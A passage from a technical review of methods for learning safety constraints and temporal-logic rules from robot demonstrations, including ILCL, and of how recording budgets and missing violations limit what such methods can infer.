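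Anwar and colleagues tested their constraint-learning method on simulated robots that move more easily backwards than forwards but must not go back more than 3 units behind the start. Agents with the learned constraint performed as well as the expert, as did agents trained with a variant of GAIL, a well-known imitation method. The two methods' results differed when the constraints were transferred from a four-legged robot to a point robot and to a four-legged robot with two disabled legs. Agents with the GAIL constraint committed no violations but earned less reward than agents trained without any constraint, apparently because the GAIL constraint forbade too much. A low violation rate therefore doesn't show that an algorithm has found the right rule, since a rule that forbids almost everything also leads to few violations.

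An engineer who only needs safe behaviour may not need to know the constraint. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) estimates the safety of states, including those that no demonstration visits, without trying to recover the constraints. However, this leaves no explicit rule that people can read and correct.

### Formulas and automata from demonstrations

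A temporal formula can express the difference between a loaded and an empty trip. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, compare the demonstrator with an agent that acts at random. If a share p of n demonstrations satisfies a candidate formula, and a share p₀ of random runs does, the probability of the formula is roughly proportional to

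exp( n · [ p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) ] )

provided p is at least p₀. Suppose five demonstrations all satisfy two formulas, one of which holds in 10 per cent of random runs and the other in 50 per cent. Their scores are 100,000 and 32, because random behaviour rarely satisfies the first formula by accident. Even if one of the five demonstrations violated the first formula, its score would be about 900.

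In their test, a robot in a grid world already knew that it had to reach a charging tile and avoid lava. Five demonstrations were meant to teach it not to recharge while wet, which requires remembering whether it has dried off since it last touched water. The algorithm found exactly this rule among 930 candidate formulas in 95 seconds. It computed p₀ for only 172 of them, because it can skip a formula if a stricter one fits the same demonstrations. In *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019) developed a related method whose running time grows polynomially with the length of the episode, while that of a naive version would grow exponentially.

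*Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) presents an algorithm that infers a rule from the extra cost a demonstrator accepts to follow it. The algorithm proposes a short formula that fits the demonstrations, then searches for a lower-cost run that also satisfies it, such as one with a shorter path. If it finds one, it rejects the formula because the formula can't explain the demonstrator's extra cost. It then records the lower-cost run as a violation and tries again, allowing longer formulas when no short one works. If the planner is complete and the true formula is among the candidates, the algorithm returns the shortest formula that explains every demonstration.

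In one example, a robot must visit a mug, a coffee machine and a goal, in that order. From a single demonstration, the algorithm couldn't infer that the coffee machine comes before the goal, because the shortest route on that floor plan visited them in that order anyway. On a second floor plan, the demonstrator took a longer route to visit the coffee machine before the goal, and the algorithm found the full rule.

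The algorithm also allows for demonstrators who use more effort than necessary. In an experiment with a robot arm, this allowance was up to 70 per cent, so only runs that took less than 59 per cent of the demonstrator's effort counted as evidence against a formula. With this allowance, the algorithm could learn nothing about the corridor from a detour 1.5 times as long as the corridor route.

An algorithm can also search for an automaton directly. Finding a small automaton that fits a set of labelled sequences is an old problem called grammatical inference, and *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) reduces learning from demonstrations to a series of such problems. If "pick, wet" is a violation and "pick, drop" isn't, a two-state automaton that forbids every entry into the corridor is enough. If "pick, drop, wet" is also permitted, the automaton needs a third state. But it could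 still start in "carrying" and wrongly forbid an entry before the first pick-up, unless the examples include a permitted sequence that begins with "wet".

If the recordings contain only loaded trips, these methods tend to choose the wrong rule for the robot. "Never enter the corridor" is stricter than the parcel rule, so fewer random runs satisfy it and the method of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues would rank it higher. The stricter rule also has a shorter formula and a smaller automaton. Choosing it reduces the robot's reward but is safe. In other cases the shorter formula is too weak, as in the coffee example, where it left out part of the required order.

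### ILCL

Cho, Jang and Park (2025) describe inverse logic-constraint learning (*ILCL*) as a game between a search over formulas and a constrained learner. The search looks for a formula that every demonstration satisfies and as many as possible of the learner's earlier runs violate. The learner finds the highest-reward policy that satisfies this formula. Suppose all of the robot's first runs enter the corridor at step 2, and the search finds a formula that forbids entering only at that step. The learner then enters at step 3, and the formula scores worse in the next round because these new runs don't violate it.

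The formulas combine temporal operators with thresholds on measured quantities, such as "the distance to the red region is greater than θ". A genetic algorithm searches for them as follows:

1. It builds a starting population of simple formulas, such as "always μ" or "μ₁ until μ₂", and adds random extensions of them. For a state with 10 measurements there are 860 simple formulas, so it uses only a sample.
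2. It fits the thresholds of each formula and computes a score, which is the share of the learner's earlier runs that violate the formula. The score is zero if even one demonstration violates it. Longer formulas lose points.
3. It keeps the best formulas and produces new ones by exchanging parts between two formulas or by replacing, deleting or inserting parts of one.
4. It repeats the last two steps until a formula accepts every demonstration and rejects every other run, or until it reaches a limit of four or five rounds.

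The learner turns the chosen formula into an automaton and works on product states. Cho and colleagues assign a cost to the whole run:

C′ = α · [1 if the run violates the formula] + (1 − α) · min(max(−ρ, 0), Υ)/Υ

Here ρ is the robustness of the formula, Υ caps the effect of severe violations, and α sets the relative weight of the two parts. This cost is known only when the run ends. To get a cost for each step, the program averages C′ over all stored runs that contain that step's product state and action.

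Suppose a violating run costs 1, and the stored runs come from the original robot, which took the shortcut with a parcel half of the time and drifted into the corridor on a tenth of those trips. Choosing the detour has a cost of 0, choosing the shortcut 0.1, and every step after the drift 1. Picking up the parcel is harmless but has a cost of 0.05, because some of the runs that began this way ended in a violation. For the parcel rule, averaging loses information, since the automaton already identifies the step that broke the rule. Averaging is more useful for rules such as "visit red, green and blue in this order", where a run can fail without any single step being at fault.

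The learner is SAC with a Lagrange multiplier. Cho and colleagues want no violations but set a small positive budget, d = εα/N, where N is the number of sampled runs and ε is below 1. A violating run costs at least α, so a single violation among the N runs raises the average cost above d. Meeting the budget therefore means having no violations in the sample, which doesn't rule out rare ones.

Finally, the program compares the policies from all rounds and returns the formula whose policy acts most like the demonstrator.

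### How well ILCL works

Cho and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks and then transferred the learned rules to new environments, such as larger maps or holes at steeper angles. They compared the method with three others that learn constraints on single states and actions, including Anwar and colleagues' method, and with two imitation methods that divide a task into stages.

ILCL had the lowest violation rates in all training environments. On the first navigation task, its rate was at most 32.5 per cent, which Cho and colleagues describe as 50.4 per cent below the best baseline. In the new environments, every baseline broke the true rule in more than 85.9 per cent of runs, except that an imitation method had a modest rate in the wiping task, where it often got stuck at the start. ILCL again had the lowest rates, but it still broke the rule in 63.3 per cent of runs in the peg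 task.

Such a violation can occur because the learned formula is wrong or because the policy doesn't obey it. To separate these causes, Cho and colleagues also took 1,000 runs that satisfied the learned formula and checked them against the true one. The table gives the results for one example formula per task, with reward relative to the expert's.

| Task | True rule | Demonstrations | Runs that break the true rule | Reward |
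|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | always avoid red, and avoid blue until reaching green | 20 | 1.3% | 0.83 |
| Navigation 2 | visit red, green and blue in this order | 20 | 18.5% | 0.69 |
| Wiping | press firmly between two points and avoid contact elsewhere | 100 | 0% | 0.97 |
| Peg in a shallow hole | keep the peg in contact with the hole and the gripper while tilting it in | 100 | 11.2% | 0.95 |

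For the peg task, 11.2 per cent is far below 63.3 per cent, so most of the violations probably came from the policy. Cho and colleagues blame the multiplier, which lets the agent accept some violations in exchange for reward, and a measure that counts a whole run as a violation if even one step is bad.

The learned formulas look different from the true ones but mostly have similar effects. In the first navigation task, the true rule and the learned rule are

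G (red > 0.2) ∧ (blue > 0.25 U green < 0.08)

(G (red > 0.205) ∧ blue > 0.267) U green < 0.081

where each colour stands for the distance to the nearest region of that colour. The learned rule keeps slightly more distance from red and blue, but it allows the agent to approach blue when it is still 0.001 too far from green. It also has a logical gap: an agent that starts at green satisfies the formula at once and may then enter red. The formula for the second task has a similar gap, because a run that starts at red satisfies it without visiting green or blue.

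The comparison shows that memory matters for these tasks, since three of the baselines can't represent an order of events. Because none of the baselines learns temporal formulas, the results don't show that the genetic search is better than other ways of finding them. All methods also received measurements chosen to match the true rule. For the delivery robot, this would mean specifying in advance that parcels and the corridor matter.

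Cho and colleagues also used a learned rule on a real robot arm, which inserted pegs into holes at three new angles after up to four hours of practice at each angle. They report these trials only as demonstrations, without a success rate.

### The budget behind the demonstrations

All these methods are better at finding what a rule forbids than how much violation its author would accept. Anwar and colleagues treat the budget as given when they define the inverse problem, then consider only a budget of zero. Because the network's ratings never quite reach 1, no policy can meet that budget, so in practice they use a very small positive number.

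The formulation in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) requires the learner's expected cost to be no higher than the demonstrator's under any candidate cost function, so the demonstrator's violation rate replaces the budget. Suppose the operator accepts 0.05 violations per delivery and takes the original shortcut, with its 10 per cent risk of drifting, half of the time. Twenty recorded deliveries contain one wet parcel on average, but there is a 36 per cent chance that they contain none, which would make the estimated budget zero.

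People who collect demonstrations may also discard the failures. Scobee and Sastry assume this for random environments, where they remove the transitions that lead to a violation and rescale the rest. If the operator deletes every delivery with a wet parcel, the shortcut appears perfectly safe, and its share of the recorded trips falls only from 50 to 47 per cent. An engineer who knows about the deletions and the risk of drifting can recover the operator's true rate, but one who doesn't will see a robot that never breaks the rule.

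The recordings also cannot show whether the operator is following a budget or a penalty. An operator who values a dry parcel at 10 finds the two routes equally good and might also take each one half of the time. The difference would appear only if the task rewards changed, because the effect of a fixed penalty depends on those rewards.

### Rules that leave no trace

Demonstrations provide no evidence for a rule that the demonstrator never had a reason to break. In a grid world with 100 demonstrations, Scobee and Sastry's algorithm missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because agents heading for the opposite corner would rarely have made that move even if it were allowed. The omission causes harm only when someone applies the inferred constraints to a task in which the forbidden move is useful. The remedy is to use demonstrations with other goals or floor plans, as in the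 coffee example.

Demonstrations may reveal only part of a rule, even when it affects behaviour. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) proves that an algorithm can be certain only about the outer layer of a forbidden region, which is no thicker than the distance the agent can travel in one step. Any path through the middle also crosses the edge, so a ban on the edge alone would explain the agent's detour as well as a ban on the whole region. If a robot moves half a metre per step, its demonstrations can prove at most that the outermost half metre of a forbidden corridor is off limits. Permission is easier to establish because, as *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020) notes, a suitable demonstration can show any safe state to be safe by passing through it.

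### One violation in twenty

Suppose the loaded robot enters the corridor in one of 20 recorded deliveries. The budget should perhaps be zero if the operator made a mistake, or about 0.05 if the operator tolerates an occasional wet parcel. If the operator had a good reason, such as a fire alarm, the rule needs an exception.

Neither ILCL nor Scobee and Sastry's algorithm can learn the parcel rule from these recordings, because both reject any constraint that even one demonstration violates. They would also fail to recover traffic law from the German highway recordings, in which 63 per cent of vehicles broke at least one rule. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues' method can still find the parcel rule, with an estimated compliance of 95 per cent. This figure measures how often the operator complied, but doesn't show whether the violations were slips or were tolerated.

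Their score can also be higher for a rule with a false exception than for the true rule. Suppose 30 per cent of random runs satisfy the parcel rule, and 31 per cent satisfy the same rule with an exception for fire alarms. If an alarm happened to sound during the one bad delivery, all 20 demonstrations satisfy the second rule, and its score is about 60 times higher. Any other event that occurred only in that run, such as a phone ringing, would have the same effect. The more events the algorithm can include in a rule, the more likely it is to find such a coincidence. To tell a real exception from a coincidence, the engineer needs recordings of other deliveries during an alarm, or can ask the operator.
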